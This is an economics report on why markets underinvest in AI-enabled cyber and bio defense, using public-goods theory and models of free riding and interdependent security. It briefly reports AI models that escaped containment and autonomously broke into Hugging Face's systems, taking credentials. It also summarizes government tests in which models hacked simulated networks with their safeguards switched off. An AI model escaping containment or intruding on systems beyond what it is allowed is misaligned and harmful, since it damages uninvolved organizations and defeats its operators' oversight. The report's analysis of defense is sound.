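# Underinvestment in AI-Enabled Defense as a Public Good

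## AI-enabled defense and why markets can supply too little of it

AI-enabled defense is the use of AI to prevent, detect, withstand or repair harm from attacks, accidents or hostile AI systems. Its most familiar branch is software security. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes agents that scan newly written code for flaws and systems that watch a network for unusual behavior, handle minor alerts and write up incidents. The strongest results so far come from controlled tests and pilots, and few operators have deployed these tools at scale.

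A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to gain access, steal data or disrupt a system, and a patch is a change to the software that removes it. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers, illustrates how much patching there is to do. Its developers patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026 alone, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Richard Horne, who heads the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave the figure and credits AI with speeding up both the finding and the fixing of vulnerabilities. The figure counts all patches, so it does not measure AI's share.

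In biosecurity, a company that makes DNA to order can use an AI model to screen orders. The model can flag a sequence that codes for a dangerous toxin even if the customer has altered it enough to evade a simple comparison with known toxins. Most of the people this screening protects will never buy DNA.

The clearest case of defense against AI systems acting against their operators' wishes came in July 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, which had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company detected the intrusion largely by using AI. According to SecurityBrief UK, language models picked out unusual signals in the company's security data, and correlating those signals exposed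 the break-in. AI agents then analyzed more than 17,000 logged events to rebuild the timeline and separate real damage from decoys. OpenAI later said that the intruders were its own models, which had broken out of containment, as Palmer (2026) reported in *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company*.

### Who pays and who benefits

Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI contained its models, yet it bore part of the harm when the containment failed. Economists call a benefit or harm to someone who took no part in the decision an externality. Vaccination is the standard example of a positive externality, because a vaccinated person is less likely to infect others. In *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity*, Dykstra and Yurcik (2026) make a similar case for computer networks. They argue that better security at one organization also protects others,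 and that markets will spend too little on security because the organization cannot capture its full value.

The severity of the problem depends partly on what kind of good the defense is. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others, and excludable if its provider can shut out people who do not pay. An hour of a security engineer's time is both, which makes it a private good. A subscription service that warns of new attacks is a club good, because the provider can cut off anyone who stops paying, but ten thousand subscribers can read the same warning as easily as ten. A public good is neither rival nor excludable. A correct patch to freely available software comes close, since anyone may download it and no download uses it up.

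A company can have good reason to turn down a defense that would benefit society as a whole. Suppose a company faces a 6% chance of a breach that would cost it $10 million and cost its customers, suppliers and other outsiders a further $50 million. A $1 million defense would remove the risk entirely. Its expected value is $0.6 million to the company and $3 million to everyone else, so buying it would produce a net gain to society of $2.6 million. The company would lose $0.4 million on the purchase, so it reasonably declines.

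The outsiders do not make up the difference because of free riding, which means benefiting from protection that others pay for while contributing little or nothing. Suppose the $3 million falls equally on ten other firms. If each put in a little over $40,000, the company would buy the defense and each contributor would receive $300,000 of protection. But any one of them would do better still by keeping its money and letting the other nine pay slightly more. No single firm will cover the whole $400,000 either, because its own stake is only $300,000.

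Even a large externality does not prove that anyone is spending too little. In the same example, the problem would disappear if one of the ten firms had $1 million at stake, because that firm could fill the gap alone and come out ahead. It would also disappear if the breach would cost the company $20 million instead of $10 million. The defense would then be worth $1.2 million to the company, which would buy it without help, and the outsiders would get their $3 million of protection as a by-product.

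Underinvestment should therefore be defined more strictly, as spending below the level at which one more dollar of defense would save society one dollar of expected loss. A buyer that considers only its own losses stops spending when one more dollar would save it just one dollar. This is too little if further spending would also protect others, but if it wouldn't, the buyer's stopping point is the same as society's. Economists have built formal models of this choice, and Dykstra and Yurcik trace the treatment of system reliability as a public good to the economist Hal Varian.

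It is easier to predict a shortfall from theory than to estimate its size. Dykstra and Yurcik themselves point out that nobody knows how many data breaches happened last year, because organizations define a breach differently, report inconsistently and miss many incidents. The 6% and the $50 million in the example would be guesses for almost any real company. This weakens any confident claim about whether markets fall far short.

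### From discovery to installation

A vulnerability passes through several hands before anyone is safer. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, divides the process into six phases, which it adapted from an international standard:

| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| Discovery | A researcher finds the flaw, with any of numerous tools and methods |
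| Reporting | The researcher tells the software's vendor, or a third-party coordinator if necessary |
| Validation and prioritization | An analyst checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against others |
| Remediation | Developers write and test a fix, ideally a patch |
| Public awareness | The public learns of the flaw and of the fix |
| Deployment | Users or administrators apply the fix to running systems |

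Different people are responsible for these steps and their costs. The vendor of a commercial product can pay for validation and remediation out of sales. For freely available software, the same work falls to an open-source maintainer, an often unpaid person who reviews and publishes changes. Reports take little effort to send, but each one takes up reviewing time that the maintainer can't spend on the next. Deployment falls to every organization that runs the software, from a large bank with a security department to a town water utility that may have no security staff.

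A patch protects only those who install it. Even if the patch is free, a hospital that hasn't installed it stays exposed, and publication can increase the hospital's risk because attackers also learn from the announcement where to look. Spending on discovery therefore provides no protection until somebody pays for the remaining steps. If AI speeds up discovery while those steps stay at human speed, the backlog of unfixed flaws grows. CSIS warns that if defenders keep to their traditional workflows, attackers will find and exploit flaws faster than legitimate users can write and deploy patches.

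### Why the question became urgent in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well advanced AI models can hack by having them break into simulated networks, called cyber ranges, without human help. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. No model had finished it before Claude Mythos Preview, made by Anthropic, which did so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to results that AISI published in April 2026.

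AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It represents a company network that had gone through a security design review, and AISI planted no route into it. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised the network in all 12 of its runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The widely repeated figures of five hours and $50 describe GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

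AISI switched off the safeguards that limit help with hacking in the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the other test conditions that affect how to interpret these numbers. The network had automated security controls but no security team to watch and respond, so the runs don't show whether the models could escape notice. A setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, but no login credentials, so they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. The network was also smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems, real users or internet connection, which gave the models less to search through but also fewer ways in. AISI regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

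The $168 is the most telling figure for the economics of defense, but it covers only the use of the model. A criminal would also have to get around the safeguards, gain a first foothold, avoid detection and turn access into money. Even so, one of the main ingredients of a skilled intrusion has become much cheaper, which should lead to more attacks.

A rising threat does not necessarily worsen the market failure, because it increases both the defense that private buyers will pay for and the defense that society needs. If the chance of a breach in the earlier example doubles to 12%, the defense becomes worth $1.2 million to the company, which will now buy it without help. The outsiders' stake also doubles, to $6 million, so additional defenses that the company would still reject may become worthwhile for society. The AISI result alone does not show whether private demand or social need rises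 faster.

In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC was describing a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Some of that rise may reflect attackers switching to AI tools rather than an increase in total attacks. None of the exploited weaknesses were new, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organizations exposed to long-standing flaws. This exposure is consistent with underinvestment, but also with organizations having judged, correctly at the time, that few attackers would bother to exploit those flaws.

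Delay reduces the time defenders have to use advanced AI to close weaknesses before attackers have comparable tools. Nobody knows how long this defenders' window will last. In evaluations during 2025, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls, trailed the best models on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months. AISI has since measured narrower gaps, though it cautions that those measurements do not predict how soon open models will match the more recent jumps in capability of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CSIS notes that most assessments put China either level with the leading US models in cyber capability already or less than a year behind. Defenders also do not get the full benefit of their lead. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that they cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

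The next questions are whether there is a shortfall in AI-enabled defense after counting everything private buyers already have reason to purchase, and which remedy fits each kind of defense. CSIS expects large technology companies to protect themselves and their users out of self-interest, and asks for public money for open-source software, smaller businesses and local utilities, so the answers probably differ by defender. A subsidy of a little over $0.4 million would change the decision of the company in the example, but it would be wasted on a buyer that was going to pay anyway, and it would do little for a hospital that already has the patch and nobody to install it.

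## Which AI defenses are private, club or public goods

Economists sort goods by two tests, rivalry and exclusion. Paul Samuelson introduced the rivalry test in 1954 when he defined a "collective consumption good" as one that everyone enjoys in common, so that each person's consumption "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption". Richard Musgrave added the exclusion test in 1959, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*.

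The two tests are independent, so they produce four classes: private goods, club goods, public goods and common resources. A common resource is rival, but it is hard to stop people from using it. Fish in the open sea are the usual example, since each boat's catch leaves less for the next and nobody can easily keep boats away.

Few goods are purely private or purely public. James Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965) addressed the range between them, which he called "the awesome Samuelson gap", by asking how many people should share a good. The answer is one person or household for a purely private good and a larger number for a swimming pool, where additional members reduce each person's share of the cost but eventually crowd the pool. As the Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) explains, the club has to choose the size of the pool and the number of members together.

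Suppose a pool costs $100,000 a year and has 100 members, who pay $1,000 each. A new member would save each of the others about $10 a year. The club should admit that person if each existing member would pay less than $10 a year to avoid the extra crowding. Otherwise, it should build a bigger pool or stop admitting members. The same calculation applies to a shared defense, although the crowding has a different source.

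### Sorting the defenses

An AI system that monitors one firm's network is a private good. Each alert it investigates takes computing power and analysts' time, and other firms get no alerts unless they buy their own systems. The firm's customers may also benefit, but other firms may be harmed. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, argues that attackers pick the target with the highest expected value, so a firm that strengthens its defenses diverts some of them to other firms. The firm then gains more than society does, and firms could buy too much monitoring. Bono makes this argument outside his formal model. It applies better to attackers who choose among targets than to those who can cheaply attack them all.

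AI review of a firm's own code is also a private good, and the owner has good reason to act on the results. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that business customers had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities within three weeks of its code-scanning tool's launch. Of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by then, maintainers had patched 75. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to ownership, since businesses fix their own code while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The comparison is loose because Anthropic did not say how many flaws its customers had found or how serious they were, and many of the open-source reports were only weeks old.

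A patch to shared open-source code passes both tests for a public good. curl, a tool and library for transferring data, has perhaps thirty billion installations, according to *The pressure* by its lead developer, Stenberg (2026). The curl team gives the code away but sells support contracts, which it can refuse to non-payers. These private sales finance a public good by letting some of the developers work on curl full time, though Stenberg wishes that more of the companies that depend on curl would pay.

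A formally verified library comes with a mathematical proof that its code meets a written specification. A computer can check the proof, and AI can help write it. Copying the library uses nothing up, so it is a public good if the publisher licenses it for free and a club good if the publisher sells access. Technology can also change which class a good belongs to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of radio, which was a public good until digital technology made it practical to exclude people who had not paid.

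Threat information is harder to place. Bono models a defender with several "attack surfaces", which could be email, cloud accounts and laptops. If the defender has a fixed capacity to process warning signs and splits it equally among *N* surfaces, the attacker's relative advantage at the outset is proportional to

*N* / (1 + *γ*(*N* − 1)).

*γ* measures how much a signal on one surface helps detection on another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). With ten surfaces, the expression equals 10 when *γ* is 0, about 1.8 when *γ* is 0.5, and 1 when *γ* is 1. Even partial sharing of signals removes most of the disadvantage of defending many surfaces.

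Bono derives this for a single organization and extends it by analogy to signals that many organizations pool. He calls the pooled signals a public good because each contributor helps everyone and captures only its own share of the benefit. But a sharing group can cut off any firm that doesn't pay or contribute, so by Musgrave's test the information is a club good. Members still free ride when they read the others' warnings and withhold their own. The club can expel them for this, but the publisher of a free patch has no such sanction against free riders.

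Buchanan asked how many members a club should have. A club that shares warnings about attacks should be unusually large, because each new member brings new signals and adds almost no crowding. It should stop growing only when attackers are likely to be reading the warnings too. Turning away a small hospital because it can't afford the fee saves the other members almost nothing.

Vetted access to a restricted cyber model is also a club good, but outsiders are excluded for a different reason, which is that admitting an attacker could do more harm than the extra defenders would do good. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview while keeping it from the public. One partner's use did not degrade the model for the others, although every query occupied chips that another partner might have wanted. Some of the benefit still reached outsiders, since a partner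 that fixes a widely used product also protects its customers.

Biological defenses include several classes of good. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in a city's wastewater and use AI to flag unexpected pathogens. A published warning is a local public good because everyone in the city can act on it, although the first warning of a pandemic would be valuable worldwide. A health agency could also withhold the result, which would make the information excludable.

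Software that screens DNA synthesis orders is a club good, because many DNA makers can run the same software and its vendor can refuse those who don't pay. But the protection from refusing a dangerous order is a public good. The DNA maker pays for the check and loses the sale, while a competitor that skips the check can charge less.

A published method for detecting misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its operators did not intend, is a public good. Running the method on one company's AI agents takes staff and computing power and is a private good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same distinction between the idea of a steam engine and any particular engine. Running the detection method also has a spillover benefit for outsiders, which is as large as the harm the agents could do outside the company. Hugging Face suffered such harm when OpenAI's models broke into its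 systems.

The table adds maintainers' reviewing time, because several of the other defenses depend on it.

| Defense | Can non-payers be shut out? | Does one use reduce another's? | Class | Who pays now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI monitoring of one firm's network | Yes | Yes | Private, with spillovers | The firm |
| AI review of a firm's own code | Yes | Yes | Private, with spillovers | The firm, and its customers through prices |
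| Patch to shared open-source code | No | No | Public | Maintainers through unpaid work, some companies, donors |
| Formally verified library | Only if sold | No | Public if free, club if sold | Research funders and technology companies |
| Threat information shared among members | Yes | Hardly | Club | Members, in fees, staff time and data |
| Vetted access to a restricted cyber model | Yes | Partly, through computing power | Club | The developer and the admitted users |
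| Early warning from wastewater | Not once published | No | Public, often local | Mainly governments |
| Screening of DNA orders | Software yes, protection no | No | Club software, public protection | DNA makers, and customers through prices |
| Research on detecting misaligned AI | Not once published | No | Public once published | AI companies, governments and charitable funders |
| Maintainers' reviewing time | With difficulty | Yes | Common resource | Maintainers and some employers |

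### How a defense changes class

Most of these labels fit only one stage of a defense. While scanning open-source code, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used it to forge the certificates that verify a website's identity, and then run a fake bank site that looked genuine.

At first, knowledge of such a flaw is excludable because the finder can keep it secret, sell it or use it to protect only its own systems. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to fix the flaw before it publishes the details. The usual convention allows 90 days from discovery, or about 45 days from the release of a patch if that comes sooner. In the meantime, Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the details. The hash reveals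 nothing about the flaw, but outsiders can later use it to confirm that Anthropic has not altered the record.

Secrecy protects users who have no patch yet, but it wastes effort because two finders can each work to discover the same flaw. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, identified 18 flaws that had already been patched before Anthropic reported them. Secrecy also makes a program hard to judge from outside. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that Anthropic was asking for trust while it withheld the details and almost none of the flaws had a patch.

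AI is making these secrets harder to keep. Open-source developers work in public, so a discussion or a small code change can hint at a flaw before they announce it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such clues into working attacks. If so, technology is making knowledge of flaws harder to restrict, the opposite of its effect on radio, and whoever finds a flaw has less time before attackers learn of it.

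Publishing the patch creates the public good. One wolfSSL fix can serve every device that uses the library. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities, about 12%. Anthropic may have missed some fixes, and some reports were only days old.

The defense becomes a private good again at installation. A technician who spends an hour updating one hospital's servers can't spend that hour at another, and the update protects only the machines that receive it. The hospital also bears the risk that the update will interrupt its work. Outsiders benefit because intruders can no longer use those servers to reach the hospital's suppliers. Anthropic cautions that its count of patches doesn't show how many users have installed them.

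A public grant that pays for a patch benefits all users at once, but a public program that pays for installation has to reach them one by one.

### Why free software can be congested

Open-source code is non-rival, but its maintainers' time is not. In *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) describe reviewers' time and expertise as a finite shared resource that contributors can overuse. The sender of a report may gain a reward or a reputation from it, while a maintainer has to spend time checking it and everyone else's reports have to wait.

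Open-source projects are receiving many more bug reports than they used to. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to receive two or three a week. By March, he said, some were getting hundreds at once. curl was receiving more than one security report a day in May, four to five times the 2024 rate.

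Curl ended its cash rewards for bug reports early in 2026 because of false reports. Better AI has since improved the reports, but the congestion remains. In his weekly email of April 11, Stenberg counted seven new security reports. The general quality was high, but the team confirmed only one as a vulnerability. Several recent reports had described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. If each of the seven took four hours to assess, assessing them all would take 28 hours, most of a working week, before anyone wrote a fix.

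The four hours are only an illustration, but Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, puts the real figure at hours to days per report. He adds that better reports take longer to assess and that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. Duplicate reports add to the work. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, called the kernel's security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people running the same AI tools were reporting the same bugs.

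Computing power is rival too, since a chip scanning one project can't scan another at the same time, but it is much easier to buy more of it. Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security, a vendor of security tools. An AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. A vendor has an interest in making the problem look large, and a team could reduce the cost by filtering the findings first. Even if filtering removed nine in ten, the review would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

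When a club becomes crowded, it can limit its membership. Open-source projects have traditionally let anyone submit a report or a change, but some now restrict access. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) mentions that Ghostty was moving to invitation-only contributions. Baltes and colleagues prefer rules that a community sets for itself, an approach they take from Elinor Ostrom's research on shared resources. They would require every bug report to include a test case or another way to reproduce the bug, whether or not the reporter used AI. Such rules make access to a maintainer's attention something like a club good, while the code stays free for everyone. They may also lead a stranger with a correct but incomplete report to give up.

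The other response is to do more of the work before a report reaches the maintainer. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. This shifts the work of checking back toward those who run the scans, but the limit remains because a maintainer still has to decide what goes into the code. Anthropic checks many of its reports before sending them, but some maintainers have still asked it to slow down because they need more time to design patches.

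### Testing the label "public good"

Writers on security often apply the label "public good" much more broadly than the two tests allow. Dykstra and Yurcik argue that cybersecurity as a whole has the classic properties of a public good. But they explain non-excludability as one party's use not preventing another's, which is non-rivalry, so they never test for excludability. One of their examples is a bank whose defenses against a hostile state force the attackers to develop new techniques. The bank's defenses are a private good, and the extra work for the attackers is an externality. Similarly, a beekeeper's bees can pollinate a neighbor's orchard without being a public good. Their example of publicly disclosing a vulnerability does pass both tests.

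The National Interest's *Cybersecurity* (2018) calls cybersecurity a public good in its subtitle, but the article treats antivirus software and a firm's own security as private goods and only information about security as public. Even that last category is too broad, because subscription services and sharing groups routinely restrict access to such information.

The right policy depends on the type of good. If a government treated the bank's defenses as a public good and paid for all of them, most of the money could replace what the bank would have spent itself. A payment or liability rule that reflects only the outsiders' share of the loss fits this case better. For threat information, the cheapest improvement may be to admit organizations that can't afford the fee. Protecting maintainers' time requires limits on its use and more paid reviewers, and rewarding people for sending more reports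 would make the congestion worse. Direct funding is best for patches, published warnings and published research, because their producers can't charge most of the people who benefit.

Buchanan was more skeptical of government remedies. He argued that people affected by an externality can often bargain with each other or form a club, and that officials rarely know the external cost well enough to set the right tax or subsidy. Threat-sharing groups support his view, since firms do form them. Open-source patches are harder to fit to it. A maintainer could try to make them a club good by releasing them only to subscribers, which would bring in money. But everyone else would keep running the flawed version, and an attacker with a subscription could study the patch to find the flaw.

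## How free riding and spillovers set the level of protection

Samuelson's 1954 paper also gave a rule for how much of a public good to provide. Everyone uses the same unit, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to each user. Society should keep buying until that sum falls to the cost of one more unit:

*MB*₁ + *MB*₂ + … + *MBₙ* = *MC*

*MB*₁ is the marginal benefit to the first user (the value of one more unit), *n* is the number of users, and *MC* is the marginal cost. If another day of security review on a shared library costs $1,000 and is worth $50 to each of 100 firms, the benefits sum to $5,000 and society should buy the day. No firm would buy it alone, because its own benefit is only $50.

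Samuelson's condition identifies the best level of protection. Models of voluntary contribution predict the level that people will reach on their own, and the shortfall is the difference between the two.

### Sum, weakest link and best shot

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three ways in which individual efforts can combine. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) applied them to computer systems. In the first, the total effort sets the level of protection, which is roughly what happens when several companies spend hours reviewing the same code. In weakest-link protection, the least protected participant sets the level for everyone, as on a network where an intruder needs only one way in. In best-shot protection, the strongest single contribution sets the level. Once one patch or vaccine works, a second adds little.

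Varian's model has two agents who choose efforts *x*₁ and *x*₂. *F* is the combined effort, which is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the two, and *P*(*F*) is the probability that the system works. A working system is worth *v*₁ to the first agent, who pays *c*₁ per unit of effort and therefore expects

*P*(*F*)*v*₁ − *c*₁*x*₁.

When the agent's own effort determines *F*, the agent adds effort until *v*₁*P*′ = *c*₁, where *P*′ is the increase in the probability from one more unit of effort. If the agents' efforts add up and both have the same cost *c*, the best level for both together satisfies (*v*₁ + *v*₂)*P*′ = *c*, which is Samuelson's condition again.

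Varian leaves *P* general. A simple example is *P*(*F*) = *F*/(1 + *F*), where two units of effort give a 67% chance that the system works, three give 75% and four give 80%. A unit costs $100,000. A working system is worth $0.9 million to firm A and $1.6 million to firm B. Acting alone, A would buy two units and B would buy three.

| How efforts combine | Who contributes | Level reached | Best level |
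|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | B alone | 3 units, 75% | 4 units, 80% |
| Weakest link | A and B equally | At most 2 units each, 67% | About 2.5 units each, 72% |
| Best shot | One firm, probably B | 3 units, 75% | 4 units, 80% |

When protection depends on the sum of the firms' efforts, B buys its three units and A buys nothing. A fourth unit would be worth $125,000 to the two firms together but only $80,000 to B, so B doesn't buy it. Varian shows that in this case the agent with the highest ratio of benefit to cost always makes all the effort, even if another agent could do it more cheaply.

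In the weakest-link case, a third unit from B would be wasted while A stays at two, so B also stops at two. The firms could also settle at a lower level, because neither gains by exceeding the other. Varian expects them to reach two units, since both prefer that to anything lower.

Varian treats best shot as equivalent to the sum, but in this example best shot has a second, worse outcome. If A has already bought two units, B can improve on that only by buying three itself. Those would cost $300,000 and be worth only $133,000 to B, so B relies on A and the system stays at 67%. Similarly, a mediocre patch can discourage people from writing a better one if they would have to start again.

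With two firms, the shortfall does little damage. In the sum case, it costs them $25,000 of a possible $1.6 million net benefit. A group of 100 firms, each like A, would still provide only two units in total, because no single firm would buy a third. The best level for the group is 29 units, and stopping at two costs it about $24 million, or 29% of the net benefit it could have had. Free software with thousands of commercial users is closer to the 100-firm case than to the two-firm case.

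When protection depends on the weakest link and all firms are identical, Varian finds that firms choose the socially best level however many there are, because each pays for its own protection and wants the same level as the others. But firms in real networks have very different costs, and the one with the highest cost relative to its benefit sets the level for all. A larger network is more likely to include a firm for which that ratio is very high. Varian concludes that systems become more reliable as they grow if efforts add up, and less reliable if the weakest link sets the level.

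The order of decisions also affects the level of protection. Suppose efforts add up and B can announce, before A decides, that it will contribute nothing. A then buys two units for itself. B's net benefit rises from $900,000 to about $1.07 million, although the chance that the system works falls from 75% to 67%. A large technology company that depends on a free library could gain from the same tactic if smaller users believed its announcement.

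People contribute more than these models predict. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the three cases with participants who moved in turn. Free riding was least common in the weakest-link case and most common in the best-shot case, as the theory predicts. The results support the ranking of the three cases more than the extreme prediction that everyone but one person contributes nothing.

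### When a neighbor's weakness makes protection worth less

A firm may invest little in protection because others already protect it, which is free riding, or because others fail to protect themselves. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) developed the second reason using the example of airline baggage. In 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. The bag containing it had entered the system in Malta and passed through Frankfurt and London, and neither airport inspected it. Pan Am would not have prevented the bombing by screening only its own passengers' bags. Similarly, a company that secures its own systems can still suffer a breach through a supplier's trusted connection.

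The model has two identical firms, and each can pay *c* for protection. *L* is the loss from a breach, here 1,000. *p* is the probability that an unprotected firm suffers a direct breach, here 0.2. *q* is the probability that a breach spreads to it from an unprotected neighbor, here 0.1. Protection removes the direct risk but not the risk from the neighbor, and a firm can suffer the loss only once. If neither firm protects itself, each expects to lose

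*pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL* = 200 + 80 = 280.

With protection at 250, each firm faces these expected costs:

| | The other firm protects itself | The other firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for protection | 250 | 350 |
| Go without | 200 | 280 |

Going without protection is cheaper in both columns, so neither firm buys it and each expects to lose 280. Both would be better off if both bought protection, at a cost of 250 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to cooperate doesn't solve it, because each firm would save 50 by breaking the promise.

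At the lower cost of 185 in Kunreuther and Heal's own example, a firm with a protected neighbor prefers to pay for protection rather than risk 200. A firm with an unprotected neighbor still declines, because it would face 285 with protection and 280 without. There are now two equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither firm would leave on its own. Either both firms protect themselves or neither does, and both prefer the first. A credible promise to protect is now enough, because each firm wants to do what the other does.

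A firm will pay up to *pL* = 200 for protection if its neighbor is protected, but only *pL*(1 − *q*) = 180 if its neighbor is not, since it may suffer the loss anyway. If protection costs less than 180, each firm buys it whatever the other does, and the externality causes no shortfall. Between 180 and 200, the firms need to coordinate. Between 200 and 280, they need enforcement or a subsidy. Above 280, both are better off without protection.

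Computer networks are harder to protect than airlines in this model. A bomb can destroy only one plane, so extra airlines spread the danger of a given bag more thinly. Malicious software can copy itself to every machine. If none of the other firms on a network of *n* has protection, the most that one firm will pay falls to

*pL*(1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1).

With the same numbers, this figure is 180 for two firms, about 77 for ten and about 1 for fifty. The calculation assumes that every firm can infect every other, so dividing a network into sealed sections would keep the figure higher.

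The result also depends on the assumption that protection stops only direct attacks. Suppose the 250 bought a system that also caught intruders arriving from the neighbor, as AI monitoring inside a network is meant to do. A firm with an unprotected neighbor would then save 280 by paying 250, so it would buy. Its neighbor, now safe from contagion, would save only 200 by buying, so it would go without. The neighbor free rides, but their combined cost is 450, less than the 500 if both bought. A shortfall reappears at higher prices. At 300, neither firm buys, although one purchase would cut their combined cost from 560 to 500.

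### How a few large firms can tip the rest

When each firm wants to follow the others, persuading a few to buy protection can be enough to bring in the rest. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) gives an example with three airlines, using a general version of the model. The loss is again 1,000. Two of the airlines have a direct risk of 0.1 and can buy protection for 85. The third has a direct risk of 0.2, pays 200 for protection, and is three times as likely as either of the others to pass on a dangerous bag.

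When no airline is protected, each of the first two would pay at most 63 for protection, so neither buys it. Once the third airline protects itself, they would each pay up to 90, and both buy. Their expected costs fall from 433 each to 85. The third airline's cost falls from 352 to 200, but it won't buy first on its own because protection is worth only 162 to it while the others are unprotected. The other two could easily afford to pay it the 38 needed to cover the shortfall.

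Heal and Kunreuther proved that if each firm's spillovers fall equally on the others, the smallest group able to tip the rest into investing in protection consists of the firms with the largest spillovers. It is also the cheapest group to persuade. In software, these firms are likely to be cloud providers and the makers of widely used products. Subsidizing every small customer could cost far more without achieving more.

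Tipping fails when protection costs a firm more than its own direct expected loss. If protection cost the two smaller airlines 120, against a direct expected loss of 100, they would decline it even if everyone else were protected. A small water utility that would need to hire its first security engineer could be in this position. Tipping also fails for complete protection, such as a fully effective vaccine, because each person who takes it makes it less valuable to the next. Research has the same problem, since a company that can use another's published method for detecting attacks has less reason to develop its own.

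### How much one firm should spend

The models so far treat protection as a purchase that a firm makes or declines, or as effort on a shared system. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a single firm should spend when it can choose any amount. If the firm spends *z*, an attack succeeds with probability *S*(*z*). *L* now stands for the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that an attack comes. The firm minimizes *S*(*z*)*L* + *z*, so it spends until one more dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar.

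For two broad classes of the function *S*, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount for a firm to spend on security never exceeds about 37% of the loss it would expect without any added security. The exact ceiling is 1/*e*, where *e* is the base of natural logarithms. Each further dollar buys less protection than the last, so the firm stops spending well before it has removed all the risk. The best amount is usually far below 37%, so the ceiling is a poor guide to budgeting.

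Gordon and Loeb also found that greater vulnerability doesn't always justify more spending. Some systems are so exposed that protecting them costs more than it saves, and the firm does better to concentrate on moderately vulnerable ones. For example, a hospital could sensibly decide not to protect an old system with no vendor support, even though the hospital's suppliers would want it fixed.

In 2015 Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended the Gordon-Loeb model to include losses to outsiders. Bono's summary of their result is that social investment exceeds private investment when attacks spread. The company from the start of this report can illustrate the gap. It faces a 6% chance of a breach that would cost it $10 million and outsiders $50 million. Assume that an attack is certain and that spending *z* dollars cuts the chance of a breach to 6% divided by (1 + *z*/100,000). This function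 belongs to one of Gordon and Loeb's two classes of breach functions.

The company's expected loss is $600,000, and its best spending is about $145,000, or 24% of that loss. Including outsiders' losses raises the expected loss to $3.6 million and the best spending to $500,000, which would lower the chance of a breach from about 2.4% to 1%. When the company spends only $145,000, the last dollar reduces the combined expected loss by $6, of which the company saves $1. The 37% ceiling also rises, from about $220,000 to $1.3 million, because it now applies to the combined loss.

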